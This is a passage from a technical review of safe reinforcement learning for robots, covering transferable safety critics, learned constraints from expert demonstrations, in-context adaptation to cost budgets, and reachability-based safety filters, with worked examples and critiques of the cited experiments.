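where h is 1 in a hazard and 0 otherwise, r is the reward for getting closer to the goal, and H and D are constants that Grbic and Risi set to 100 and 15. If r is 0.02 and the policy has full control, the instinct earns 0.3 outside a hazard and −29.7 inside one. It also earns less whenever it intervenes without need, because m is then lower.

The formula contains the task's reward, so the instinct isn't task-agnostic in the strict sense. It learns to avoid hazards while still letting one particular policy reach its goal. As written, the formula also gives a large positive reward for being in a hazard while moving away from the goal, because it multiplies two negative numbers. This case may have been rare, since the frozen policy was good at approaching goals.

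Grbic and Risi then combined the instinct with an untrained policy on new tasks in a modified Safety Gym. This agent committed far fewer violations during training than a standard agent and performed about as well. Pre-training an ordinary policy among hazards, without an instinct, also reduced violations, but by much less. Hazards looked the same to the robot in every task; otherwise, the instinct would have had little to recognise.

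### Adding the estimate to what the agent sees

Rejecting actions can make an agent too cautious, and so can heavy penalties early in training. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* with an agent that has to cross an island without stepping into water. After a few early failures, a standard agent gave every state a similarly low value and stepped back and forth near its starting point until time ran out. When the researchers gave the agent its distance to the nearest water as an extra input, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

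Robots rarely have such a distance available, so Mani and colleagues train a network to estimate it. Their *steps-to-cost model* takes a state and outputs a probability distribution over the number of steps until the next unsafe state. In Safety Gym, the distribution covers the next 80 steps in bins of four, which gives 20 probabilities. The agent receives these probabilities along with its usual observations. They don't block any action, and a standard algorithm such as CPO still has to keep cost within the budget.

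The labels come from the agent's own episodes. If the robot enters a hazard at step 60, the state at step 50 gets the label 10, which belongs to the third bin (steps 9 to 12). If an episode contains no unsafe state, every state in it gets the maximum label, 80. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct bin. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the loss from 1.61 to 0.69.

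A distribution gives more information than a critic's single number. A critic can assign a value near 0.1 both to a state with a 10% chance of immediate failure and to a state that leads to certain failure in about six steps. The robot should stop what it is doing in the first state but still has time to change course in the second.

Before testing transfer, Mani and colleagues trained the model and the policy together from scratch. On PointGoal1, a Safety Gym task in which a simple robot moves to a series of goals among hazards, adding the model's representation raised CPO's return from 6.3 to 11.6 and lowered its rate of unsafe steps during training from 1.61 to 1.49 per hundred. The limit of 10 unsafe steps per episode corresponds to 1.0 per hundred, so the excess fell by about a fifth, but the average training episode still exceeded the limit. On PointButton1, where the robot has to press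 the correct button, the return rose from 0.9 to 2.2 and the rate of unsafe steps fell from 1.64 to 1.53 per hundred.

The advantage held at more than one cost limit. Mani and colleagues varied CPO's limit on a walking task and on a task where a robot hand turns a pen, and plotted the final return against the total cost accumulated during training. CPO had a better trade-off between the two with the representation. On PointGoal1, the representation raised the return more with camera images (from 2.5 to 8.1) than with distance sensors. Estimating danger from raw pixels is harder, so a separate training signal for it probably helps more.

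### From pressing buttons to reaching goals

Mani and colleagues tested transfer by training on PointButton1 and then moving to PointGoal1. They either held the steps-to-cost model fixed (*frozen*) or kept training it on the new task (*fine-tuned*). The policy started from scratch in one set of runs and was also carried over from PointButton1 in the other.

| Policy at the start | Safety representation | Result on PointGoal1 |
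|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None (ordinary CPO) | The baseline |
| Untrained | Learned from scratch on PointGoal1 | Better final performance than with the frozen representation |
| Untrained | From PointButton1, frozen | Faster learning than the baseline, and cost within the limit sooner |
| Untrained | From PointButton1, fine-tuned | Final performance similar to learning the representation from scratch, and cost within the limit sooner |
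| From PointButton1 | None | Faster learning than the baseline |
| From PointButton1 | From PointButton1, frozen | Much faster learning than with the transferred policy alone |
| From PointButton1 | From PointButton1, fine-tuned | Faster still, with cost better controlled |

The frozen representation helped even an agent that already had a trained policy. But agents that learned a new representation on PointGoal1 eventually did better, which Mani and colleagues attribute to differences in where the unsafe states are. Fine-tuning the transferred representation closed most or all of that gap and kept the early safety advantage.

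A frozen model also worked when the new task's cost budget differed from the original. This makes sense because the distance to a hazard doesn't depend on how many hazards an agent may enter. A critic that predicts whether the agent will exceed its budget would have to change with the budget.

The evidence covers only one transfer, from PointButton1 to PointGoal1, and that direction was favourable. PointButton1 has hazard zones, moving objects and wrong buttons, while the dangers in PointGoal1 are mainly hazard zones, so the training data already covered most of what the model needed. The reverse transfer would be a harder test, because training only on PointGoal1 would give the model no examples of moving objects or of violations caused by touching the wrong button.

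The robot's sensors also affect how much can transfer. In the original Safety Gym, the robot detects the goal and the correct button with the same sensor. Grbic and Risi point out that a policy for reaching goals would therefore transfer perfectly to pressing buttons, and they separated the two sensors to make their test harder. Mani and colleagues merged all the sensors into one that reports the nearest object and its type, because the two tasks otherwise have inputs of different sizes. A safety component can be reused only if later tasks give it compatible inputs.

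As with SaGui, the target task kept its own cost signal and budget in every run, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a transferred estimate could keep an agent safe on a task without a cost signal.

### The behaviour behind the estimate

A critic's estimate of danger depends on what the agent does next as well as on the state. Suppose a robot is carrying a glass close to the edge of a table. Under a careless policy, the glass has a 50% chance of falling at the next step, and under a careful one, 2%. With γ = 0.7, a critic trained on the careless policy will estimate the danger at about 0.35, and one trained on the careful policy at about 0.014. If the threshold is 0.1, the first critic will reject the same action in the same state that the second allows.

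A critic that learns from an early, clumsy policy can reject actions that a later policy could take safely. Srinivasan and colleagues identified this problem and proposed training the critic on a policy whose actions it has already filtered. Safe actions should then get low danger estimates, because the filter prevents reckless moves afterwards. In practice, the critic overestimated danger at the start of training and rejected most safe actions. They therefore collected data with the filtered policy but calculated the critic's training targets with the unfiltered one, and trained the critic only on recent episodes.

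Underestimating danger is the more dangerous error. A critic trained on a careful policy may give a low estimate to an action that is safe only if careful behaviour follows, and a new policy rewarded for speed may not behave carefully. For states that no earlier policy visited, the critic's estimate is an extrapolation and could be too high or too low. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their method keeps the risk below the threshold throughout learning on the new task, but the proof assumes that the critic is accurate and that the pre-training data cover every state and action the agent will meet there. The coverage assumption is more likely to fail the more the new task differs from the old one, and they leave the handling of unfamiliar states to future work.

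Mani and colleagues try to make their estimate depend less on behaviour by learning from many past policies. Giving CPO the current policy's expected risk instead didn't help, because CPO already learns a similar quantity. This expected risk is close to what a safety critic estimates. A distribution over steps trained only on the current policy's episodes did help, but less than one trained on a wider range of policies.

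However, their method still depends on the agent's behaviour. The model trains on a limited store of recent episodes and discards the oldest, because data from very different policies would make the model less relevant to the current policy. The labels also record how soon the agent actually reached a hazard, not how soon it could have. A state close to a hazard therefore looks safe if every recent policy turned away from the hazard. An estimate independent of the policy would have to describe whether *any* policy could avoid failure from that state, which reachability-based filters try to calculate.

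The limited horizon is another weakness. Mani and colleagues describe a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. At its entrance, the danger is already unavoidable but too many steps away for the model to represent. A critic with a discount of 0.7 has the same problem when the danger is only seven steps away. Whether this matters can depend on the task, because a faster robot covers more distance in the same number of steps and needs more room to stop.

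### What it costs to correct the estimate

If a critic is too pessimistic, the agent may never try the action that would show the estimate is wrong, so the error can persist unless similar actions provide enough evidence to correct it. An agent with an overly optimistic critic will eventually take the action and fail, and training can correct the estimate only after the accident. Starting with a pessimistic critic is therefore safer, but it slows learning on the new task.

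Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, follow this approach for changes in the dynamics, such as a joint that has lost power. They use *meta-learning*, which looks for initial network parameters that adapt well to new data. For each training environment i, the algorithm takes a trial step from the shared parameters ψ,

ψᵢ′ = ψ − α∇Lᵢ(ψ),

where Lᵢ is the critic's loss in that environment and α is a step size. It then changes ψ to reduce the losses *after* these trial steps. The result may not be a very good critic for any one environment, but a small dataset from a new environment should be enough to make it one. The agent then learns its task with the two-policy recovery method, and the critic continues to train.

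Most of the recorded data came from unsafe behaviour, so the critic overestimates danger at first. Luo and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the overestimate prevents early accidents and shrinks as the critic adjusts to the new task policy.

In five simulated problems, MESA reduced violations in unseen environments by up to half, with similar task performance. The benefit was clearest for a running "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", each with a disabled joint. In two navigation problems, pooling all the old data and training an ordinary critic worked almost as well. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the changed dynamics had little effect on which behaviours were safe. MESA was no better than the existing methods at balancing a longer pole.

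The datasets give some idea of how many violations the adaptation needs.

| New environment | Violations in each training dataset | Violations in the data from the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 680 in 10,000 steps | 15 in about 100 steps |
| Navigation 2 | 1,200 in 10,000 steps | 36 in about 200 steps |
| Longer pole | 4,500 in about 20,000 steps | 200 in 1,000 steps |
| Cheetah with a disabled joint | 14,000 in about 400,000 steps | 2,400 in 40,000 steps |
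| Ant with a disabled joint | 113,000 in about 400,000 steps | 11,200 in 40,000 steps |

Each problem had between 3 and 25 training datasets. The published violation curves leave out the period before learning began, when a random policy acted in the new environments. For the navigation problems and the walking robots, the counts may exaggerate the number of separate accidents, because episodes continued after a violation and one fall could be counted many times. Even so, 2,400 unsafe steps with a damaged robot would be a lot on real hardware.

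Luo and colleagues also tested smaller datasets for the cheetah. Performance barely dropped with a quarter of the data but deteriorated with an eighth. A quarter is 10 episodes, which would contain about 600 violations if the proportion stayed the same. The critic also adapted to joints that had lost only part of their power, although it had trained only on complete failures.

These figures are for a robot whose dynamics changed while its task stayed the same. A new task in a familiar environment should require less correction, because the same actions still have the same effects. Mani and colleagues' transfer from buttons to goals is the closest test of this, but they report safety only as learning curves and don't give the total number of violations during fine-tuning. In the original training on PointButton1, 1.53 of every hundred steps were unsafe, or about 15,300 per million.

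## Can constraints shared by many tasks be learned from data?

Correcting a transferred estimate of danger takes unsafe data, sometimes thousands of unsafe steps. Recordings of a safe expert are a less harmful source. *Inverse constraint learning* uses them to infer what is forbidden from the rewarding behaviour that the expert avoided. In simulation, it has recovered simple constraints almost exactly, and agents did about as well under the learned constraint as under the true one, but the main experiments did not test it on held-out tasks. In a newer approach, an agent learns what to avoid from its own recent experience. This has worked on unseen layouts but needs a cost signal on every new task.

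### From a detour to a constraint

Suppose a robot can move up, down, left or right on a three-by-three grid of floor tiles, with a vase on the middle tile. Its task is to get from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side in as few moves as possible. The direct route takes two moves but breaks the vase, so a safe expert goes along the top row, which takes four. An observer who knows the reward but not about the vase can infer that the direct route is forbidden. The middle tile is the only one on that route that the expert avoided, so the constraint must apply to that tile.

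It is less clear whether the three bottom tiles are safe. The expert didn't use them, but a route along the bottom would also have taken four moves, so choosing the top row isn't evidence that they are unsafe. Eight constraints fit the demonstration, because each bottom tile could be safe or unsafe. The strictest forbids every tile the expert didn't visit, which would rule out any later task with a goal in the bottom row.

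Learning algorithms tend to learn this strictest constraint. An agent in training usually acts with some randomness, so it occasionally visits every reachable tile. An algorithm that compares the agent with the expert will find that only the agent enters the bottom row, and will forbid the row. Kim and colleagues expect such a constraint to generalise poorly, because it forbids everything the expert didn't do instead of only what is unsafe. A second task solves the problem here. If another expert walks along the bottom row from corner to corner, those three tiles must be safe, and only the middle tile remains forbidden.

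Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possible forbidden sets on a 5×5 grid whose true forbidden region is U-shaped. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Each demonstration eliminates the sets that contain a tile the expert visited. Each shorter route the expert didn't take eliminates the sets in which that whole route is safe.

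| Forbidden sets still possible | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the tiles that experts visited | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using the shorter routes they passed up | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

More demonstrations can't separate the last three sets because these sets differ only in two doubtful tiles, and no task has a shorter route that passes through just one of those tiles.

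### What demonstrations can't reveal

Chou and colleagues also prove a more general limit on learning constraints from demonstrations. If a robot moves at most 10 cm per step and an obstacle is a metre wide, demonstrations can prove only the outermost 10 cm of the obstacle unsafe. Any route to the interior first passes through this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided the route. This hardly matters for the same robot, since it can't reach the interior without crossing the layer. But a robot with a longer stride could step over the layer into the interior, which no demonstration had shown to be unsafe.

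Some demonstrations provide no evidence about what is forbidden. For example, if an expert trying to take the shortest path walks straight to the goal, there was no shorter route that a constraint could have made the expert avoid.

Grids also become impractical as the number of variables rises. In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019) instead assume that the forbidden region has a known type of shape, such as a union of boxes, and infer its position and size. This lets them draw conclusions about states that no demonstration visited, and it worked for a robot arm with seven joints. If the type of shape is unknown, their method can approximate the region with simple boxes, but its guarantees then depend on using enough boxes.

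A learned constraint may also include more than the harm itself. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, give the example of a driver in a forest. To avoid hitting a tree, the driver must also avoid every state from which a crash is inevitable. The best policies are the same whether the rule is to avoid the trees or to avoid all those states, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two rules. Qadri and colleagues prove that an idealised version of inverse constraint learning recovers the larger set, called the *backward reachable tube*.

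That set depends on the car. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. On mud that halves its braking, it needs 80 metres. A constraint learned on the dry track would therefore allow the car to be 60 metres from a tree at that speed, but on mud it could not avoid a crash from there if it had no room to swerve. Reusing the constraint for a new task avoids this problem if the car and surface stay the same, but reusing it in a new environment may not.

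### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues treat the search for a constraint as a game. One player trains policies to earn reward. The other chooses a cost function c from a set of candidates, trying to make the policies look less safe than the expert. The problem is

max J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) for every candidate c,

where π_E is the expert's policy. The agent must therefore be at least as safe as the expert by every measure in the set, but it is free to earn more.

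The algorithm starts with an arbitrary candidate constraint and trains a policy under it with a PID Lagrangian method, using the expert's cost as the budget. It then looks for a new constraint that assigns high cost to the states its policies have visited so far and low cost to the expert's states. In practice, the constraint is a small network that learns to label the two groups 1 and −1. The algorithm repeats both steps and keeps the constraint that does best on validation data. On the nine-tile floor, the first policy might go straight through the vase. The next constraint would forbid the middle tile, and the next policy would go around it.

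With several tasks, each has its own policy and Lagrange multiplier, but all the policies share one constraint. This constraint has to distinguish all the policies from all the experts at once, so it is penalized for forbidding a tile that any expert uses. The learned constraint doesn't contain any task's reward, but the algorithm needs the reward of every training task to identify which rewarding behaviour the experts passed up. A 2023 method by David Lindner and colleagues avoids this requirement by allowing only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. Kim and colleagues object that an agent restricted this way could do very badly on a new task.

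The number of tasks needed depends on the goal. In Kim and colleagues' proof, identifying an arbitrary cost function completely requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, or 36 for nine tiles and four moves. (Two demonstrations were enough earlier because each tile was simply safe or unsafe.) Fewer tasks may be enough for safety on average over new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. The number the proof requires then grows with the square of the episode length, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. A learned constraint that is safe on average can still fail on a particular task.

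### How close the learned constraint came

Kim and colleagues first tested single tasks with a simulated ant that earns reward by moving forward. The hidden constraint was either a speed limit or a line the ant must not cross. The experts were agents trained under the true constraint, so comparing the new agent with the expert also compares the learned constraint with a hand-written one. The table gives averages over three seeds.

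| Hidden constraint | Rounds | Error in the learned constraint | Return, compared with the expert | Violations, compared with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 0.052 | 569 lower | 270 lower |
| Line | 10 | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Speed limit | 1 | 0.249 | 12 lower | 244 higher |
| Speed limit | 10 | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |

After ten rounds, the agent earned more reward than the expert in both cases. It was also safer than the expert under the line constraint, but violated the speed limit somewhat more. The higher returns don't show that a learned constraint is better than the true one, because the agent started each round by copying the expert and then trained further.

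The test also favoured the learned constraint, because Kim and colleagues gave it only the relevant variable, speed or position, and had it fit a straight-line rule. A designer who knows that speed is the relevant variable already knows much of what is needed to write a speed limit. *ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints on the order of events, likewise gives every method it compares the features that the true constraint uses.

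The experts don't have to be optimal. The method of Chou and colleagues needs demonstrations within a known margin of the best possible, because a shorter route that a careless expert overlooked may be safe. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, their algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the agent still got more reward than the noisy experts and was just as safe.

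In the multi-task test, the ant had to reach one of ten goals on the far side of a maze. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. A constraint learned from one goal contained imaginary walls that blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then averaging the ten, or taking their highest value at each point, didn't work either. A single network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze, and the agents matched the experts' return and violations.

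This supports the argument for pooling tasks, but it doesn't test reuse, because Kim and colleagues supplied expert data for all ten goals. With an eleventh goal, the network might have missed a wall or predicted one that wasn't there. *ILCL* uses a stricter test, transferring learned constraints to randomly generated environments and training a new policy in each. Other researchers have since used Kim and colleagues' multi-task formulation to build safety filters, as in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025). *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) applies constraint learning to collision avoidance with a quadcopter and a swimming robot.

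### Adapting to a cost budget from recent experience

Even with a perfect shared constraint, each new task needs its own multiplier. *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate it without training on the new task. The method calculates how well each old policy would do on the new reward and constraint, then uses these scores to set the multiplier and to choose among the old policies' actions. In three simulated settings, agents using this method visited unsafe states less often than agents using other transfer methods. The method needs no experts, but every task must supply its own reward and constraint signals.

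*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) goes further and leaves the agent's network unchanged on the new task. The network receives a record of the agent's recent states, actions, rewards and costs, including those from earlier episodes. If the agent hit an obstacle in its first episode, the collision is part of the input in the second, and the agent can take another route. The network learns to use such records during *pretraining* on many different tasks.

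Their method, SCARED, also has to keep each episode within a cost budget δ. Pretraining maximises the total return over all episodes minus

λ Σ max(J_c,k − δ, 0),

where J_c,k is the expected cost of episode k. Suppose the budget is 5 and three successive episodes have expected costs of 9, 6 and 2. The penalty is λ × (4 + 1 + 0), so the agent has no reason to make the third episode safer still. The multiplier λ then rises in proportion to the worst excess, which is 4. Within each episode, the agent also receives its remaining budget, which falls from 5 to 3 after two collisions. Moeini and colleagues prove that any policy at which these updates settle is optimal and within budget, but not that training will reach one.

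### Unseen obstacle layouts

In the harder test, the agent can't see the goal or the obstacles. One version is a 9×9 grid with, for example, 25 obstacles, where the agent knows only its own position and has 30 steps per episode. The other uses a simulated point robot or car without distance sensors. Goals and obstacles are mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, during pretraining, but mostly near the edges during testing. On the grid, the pretraining formula gives a tile one unit from the centre about 4.5 times the weight of a tile four units away, and the test formula reverses that ratio.

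SCARED's return rose and its cost fell as the agent gained experience on these layouts, and it outperformed every baseline. The next best method, a network trained to imitate the training histories of PPO-Lagrangian agents, improved more slowly on the grid. With the robots, its return rose but its cost didn't fall. Two methods that do update their weights on the new task also failed to become both safe and successful.

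SCARED also responded to the stated budget, earning higher returns when the budget was larger, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. But the tested budgets were all in the range used in pretraining, and some were loose. On a grid with 25 obstacles, an agent that spent 30 steps on randomly chosen tiles would incur a cost of about 9.3 on average, so an agent needs little caution to stay within a budget of 10. The results for lower budgets, down to 1, are more informative.

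These layouts change the positions of the goal and the obstacles together, which is harder than changing the reward alone. In every layout, the agent still has to find a goal while avoiding obstacles. Moeini and colleagues prove that the distributions of pretraining and test layouts would not overlap if the preference for the centre or the edges were infinitely strong. At the strength they used, the distributions still overlap.

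### Unseen target velocities

Moeini and colleagues call their test with a simulated cheetah and ant more straightforward than the layout test. They left the test's target speeds out of pretraining but took them from the same range as the training speeds, in increments of 0.05 of a reference speed, so the agent could largely interpolate between speeds it had trained on.

SCARED again increased its return and reduced its cost over successive episodes. The imitation baseline did worse with the ant than on the grid, because its cost rose while its return fell. SafeMeta, one of the methods that update their weights, increased its return over time but didn't reduce its violations.

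### What people still have to provide

On a new task, an agent with a constraint learned from demonstrations needs only the task's reward, but someone must first find safe experts for a varied set of tasks and specify each task's reward. SCARED doesn't need experts, but a person has to choose a budget, and the new environment has to supply a cost signal throughout. For example, a kitchen robot using SCARED would need a sensor that detects broken plates, and it might have to break one to learn where the danger is. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the budget may take expert knowledge, and that the method doesn't remove the risk from hazards the cost signal leaves out.

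The reported violations also exclude any during pretraining, which took about a million steps for the grid. No baseline was fully trained under a constraint on each held-out layout, which matters more for a comparison with task-specific constraints. The experiments therefore show that SCARED adapts better than other methods built for fast adaptation, but not how much return it loses by skipping full training on each layout.

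## Does overriding unsafe actions cost task performance?

An agent trained with SCARED may have to hit an obstacle before it learns to avoid it. A safety filter can prevent even the first collision, because it checks each action before the robot carries it out and overrides unsafe ones. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that learns with a perfect filter can eventually earn as much return as the best policy that never fails, although many researchers have assumed that overriding the agent lowers its return. The filters that engineers can build are imperfect, and they can still lower return by blocking safe actions that the task needs or by making the task harder to learn.

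### When failure is no longer avoidable

Designers usually define the failure set through a *margin* g(s), which is negative in failure states and zero or positive everywhere else. For a cart rolling towards a wall, the margin can be the distance to the wall in metres. Suppose that in each step the cart covers as many metres as its speed, and can then change its speed by at most 1. At speed 3, it needs at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop. If the wall is 4 metres away, the cart hasn't failed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing.

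A filter therefore has to keep the agent inside the *maximal safe set*, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever. For the cart at speed 3, these are the states at least 6 metres from the wall. All other states belong to the backward reachable tube. Inverse constraint learning tends to recover this tube instead of the failure set.

The standard way to calculate the maximal safe set is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which *CrossSafe* (2026) summarises. Each state has a value V(s), the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. This value satisfies

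V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)},

where s′ is the state that follows action a. In words, the smallest margin from now on is either the current one or the smallest one after the best available action, whichever is lower. If the cart is 7 metres from the wall at speed 3 and brakes as hard as it can, its successive distances are 7, 4, 2 and 1, so V = 1. From 4 metres they are 4, 1, −1 and −2, so V = −2. The safe states are those where V is at least zero, and the best fallback action is the one with the highest V(s′).

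A filter can use these values to check a proposed action. Suppose the cart is 9 metres away at speed 3. If it keeps its speed, it will next be 6 metres away at speed 3, where V = 0, so the filter allows the action. If it speeds up to 4, it will also be 6 metres away but will need 10 metres to stop, so V = −4 and the filter brakes instead.

The recursion doesn't include the task's reward, so V is the same for every task with the same dynamics and failure set. Unlike a safety critic's estimate, V doesn't depend on how any particular agent behaves. To allow for outside forces such as wind, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) always assumes the worst-case disturbance.

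The recursion is harder to learn from than to state. Suppose the cart has stopped 1 metre from the wall and can't move again. Then V = min{1, V}, which is true for V = 1 but also for V = −5, so a network that starts with the wrong estimate of −5 will never correct it. Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this in 2019 with a discount factor, and *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains their equation. In the notation used here, it is

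V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}.

With γ = 0.9, one update moves the estimate from −5 to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4, and further updates bring it towards 1. But distant crashes then count for less, so a state that is certain to lead to a crash can have a positive value. This error disappears as γ approaches 1; Oh and colleagues used γ = 0.995.

### Looking up a value or simulating the fallback

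According to Oh and colleagues, calculating V exactly becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables. For larger problems, engineers train a neural network to approximate V, along with a fallback policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) distinguishes two ways for a filter to check an action.

A *value-based* check rejects an action if the network's estimate for it is below a threshold. This is fast, but an error in the network can let a dangerous action through. A *rollout-based* check simulates the proposed action followed by the fallback policy for a fixed number of steps, and allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Errors in the network no longer affect safety, because the filter has tested whether the robot can reach a safe state. This check requires an accurate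 simulator and a state in which the robot can remain safely.

Rollouts can make the filter reject safe actions because they test only one fallback policy. Suppose the cart's fallback policy brakes gently, taking two steps to lose each unit of speed. From speed 3, the cart needs 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 12 metres to stop. The filter will reject any action that brings the cart within 12 metres of the wall at speed 3, although hard braking would stop it in 6. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) notes that simulating a single fallback policy may end in failure even though another policy would keep the system safe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that a fixed fallback policy generally certifies only part of the maximal safe set.

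Training the filter to intervene as little as possible can reduce over-caution. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a learned policy as the filter. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each step in the safe set and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it, which is −100 if γ is 0.99. A further term penalises large corrections, which discourages the filter from changing harmless actions.

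### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues compare two problems. In the *safety-critical* problem, the agent maximises expected return using only policies that avoid the failure set with probability 1. In the *filtered* problem, the agent may propose any action, and the filter is part of the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the environment executes φ(s, a), which is either a or the filter's substitute.

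A filter is *perfect* if, at every state in the maximal safe set, it outputs a safe action and leaves safe actions unchanged. An action is safe only if all of its possible outcomes, however unlikely, stay in the maximal safe set.

The proof rests on a simple observation. Because the filter's output is always safe, the agent can't carry out an unsafe action. Because safe actions pass through unchanged, it can carry out any safe one. The agent therefore has exactly the same choices in both problems, and for any estimate V of later return (here V is about reward, not margins),

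max over all a of {r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)]} = max over safe a of {r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]}.

The left side is one step of the standard calculation of the best possible return in the filtered problem, and the right side is the same step in the safety-critical problem. With a discount factor below 1, repeating this step leads to a unique solution, so the best possible return is the same in both problems. The result also holds for nearly optimal policies. If an agent's return is within 0.5 of the best in the filtered problem, the actions it carries out earn a return within 0.5 of the best safe policy's.

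The theorem assumes that every episode starts in the maximal safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the reward and the filter don't change over time. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists. For example, if a gust of wind could have any strength, every action might have a tiny chance of ending in failure, and the maximal safe set could be empty. A filter that is still learning violates the assumptions because it changes over time.

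Under these assumptions, the agent is safe throughout training, whichever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that provably converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place, as long as its other conditions hold, such as trying every relevant action often enough. The theorem doesn't cover how long convergence takes. Oh and colleagues conclude that a designer can compute the filter once and use it for any number of tasks if the dynamics and the failure set stay the same.

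### Three choices and four outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot makes a single decision among three options. A shortcut has an expected return of 10 but a 1% chance of failure, a safe route earns 8, and waiting earns 0. A perfect filter blocks only the shortcut, so the robot can earn at most 8. An over-cautious filter also blocks the safe route, so the robot can only wait and earns 0.

An agent with a 1% failure budget can take the shortcut and earn 10. With a 0.5% budget, it can choose between the shortcut and the safe route with equal probability and earn 9 on average. The filtered agent earns 8, which is the most any policy that never fails can earn, so its lower return comes from ruling out failure and not from the filter. Safety still trades off against return, but the theorem shows that a filter adds no further loss once the designer has ruled out failure entirely.

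A reward penalty could lead to the same choice as the perfect filter, but only with the right weight, which the filter doesn't need. With a penalty of λ per failure, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.01λ on average, so the agent prefers the safe route only if λ is above 200.

The example also shows why the agent should train with the filter in place. Suppose the filter replaces the shortcut with waiting. An agent trained without the filter will keep proposing the shortcut and earn 0, while one trained with it will learn that proposing the shortcut earns nothing and will propose the safe route instead. In continuous control, an agent unaware of its filter may move jerkily because the filter repeatedly overrides its unsafe actions.

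An over-cautious filter reduces return only if it blocks something the task needs. For example, a filter that keeps a cart unnecessarily far from a wall may not affect a task in the middle of the room, but may prevent the cart from fetching something beside the wall.

### Two driving tasks

Oh and colleagues tested both kinds of filter with the Car robot from Safety Gymnasium, which has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely. In the Goal task, the robot earns reward for approaching and reaching a fixed goal without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

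The filtered agents were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and compared with two other agents. One used SAC without a filter, and its episodes ended at the first violation. This gave it some incentive to avoid violations, since it could earn no more reward after one. The other comparison agent used CPO with a cost budget. Each method was run with five random seeds.

| Method | Goal, after 100,000 steps | Circle, after 150,000 steps |
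|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | No violations; return about equal to SAC's | No violations; highest return |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some violations, but fewer than SAC or CPO; return about equal to SAC's | Some violations, but fewer than SAC or CPO; return about equal to SAC's |
| SAC without a filter | Second-most violations | Most violations |
| CPO | Most violations; much lower return | Second-most violations; almost no return |

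The rollout-based filter raised return on Circle and didn't reduce it on Goal. Plain SAC could in principle have learned the same policy on Circle, so the filter must have made learning easier. Oh and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for speed inside a walled area will often crash while exploring. The filter prevents those crashes, which leaves more useful experience to learn from. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles, and the filter didn't speed up learning as much.

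The comparison with CPO is less informative. CPO learns only from fresh experience and typically needs far more steps than SAC. When Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence, it matched the other methods on Goal. On Circle, it matched plain SAC and the value-based filter but performed worse than the rollout-based one. They state that all the methods had the same model capacity, but their appendix lists 64 neurons per layer for CPO and 256 for the SAC agents. A version of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier would have better tested whether a filter can match a task-specific constraint, because the two agents would have shared a learning algorithm.

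The experiments also don't fully test the theorem, because neither filter was perfect. The value-based filter allowed some violations. The rollout-based filter was safe, but it may have blocked safe actions because it relied on a single fallback policy. Its high returns show that it was permissive enough for these two tasks.

### Violations and tuning outside the count

The violation counts cover only the training of the task policy. Before that, Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy and the value network for 2 million steps, 20 times as long as they trained the Goal agents and 13 times as long as the Circle agents. Episodes ended whenever the robot failed, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened. If the robot failed once every 10,000 steps, that would add 200 to the violation count.

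These failures would be a serious obstacle on a real robot. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learning these values takes many samples, which makes it hard to guarantee safety while the filter is still being learned.

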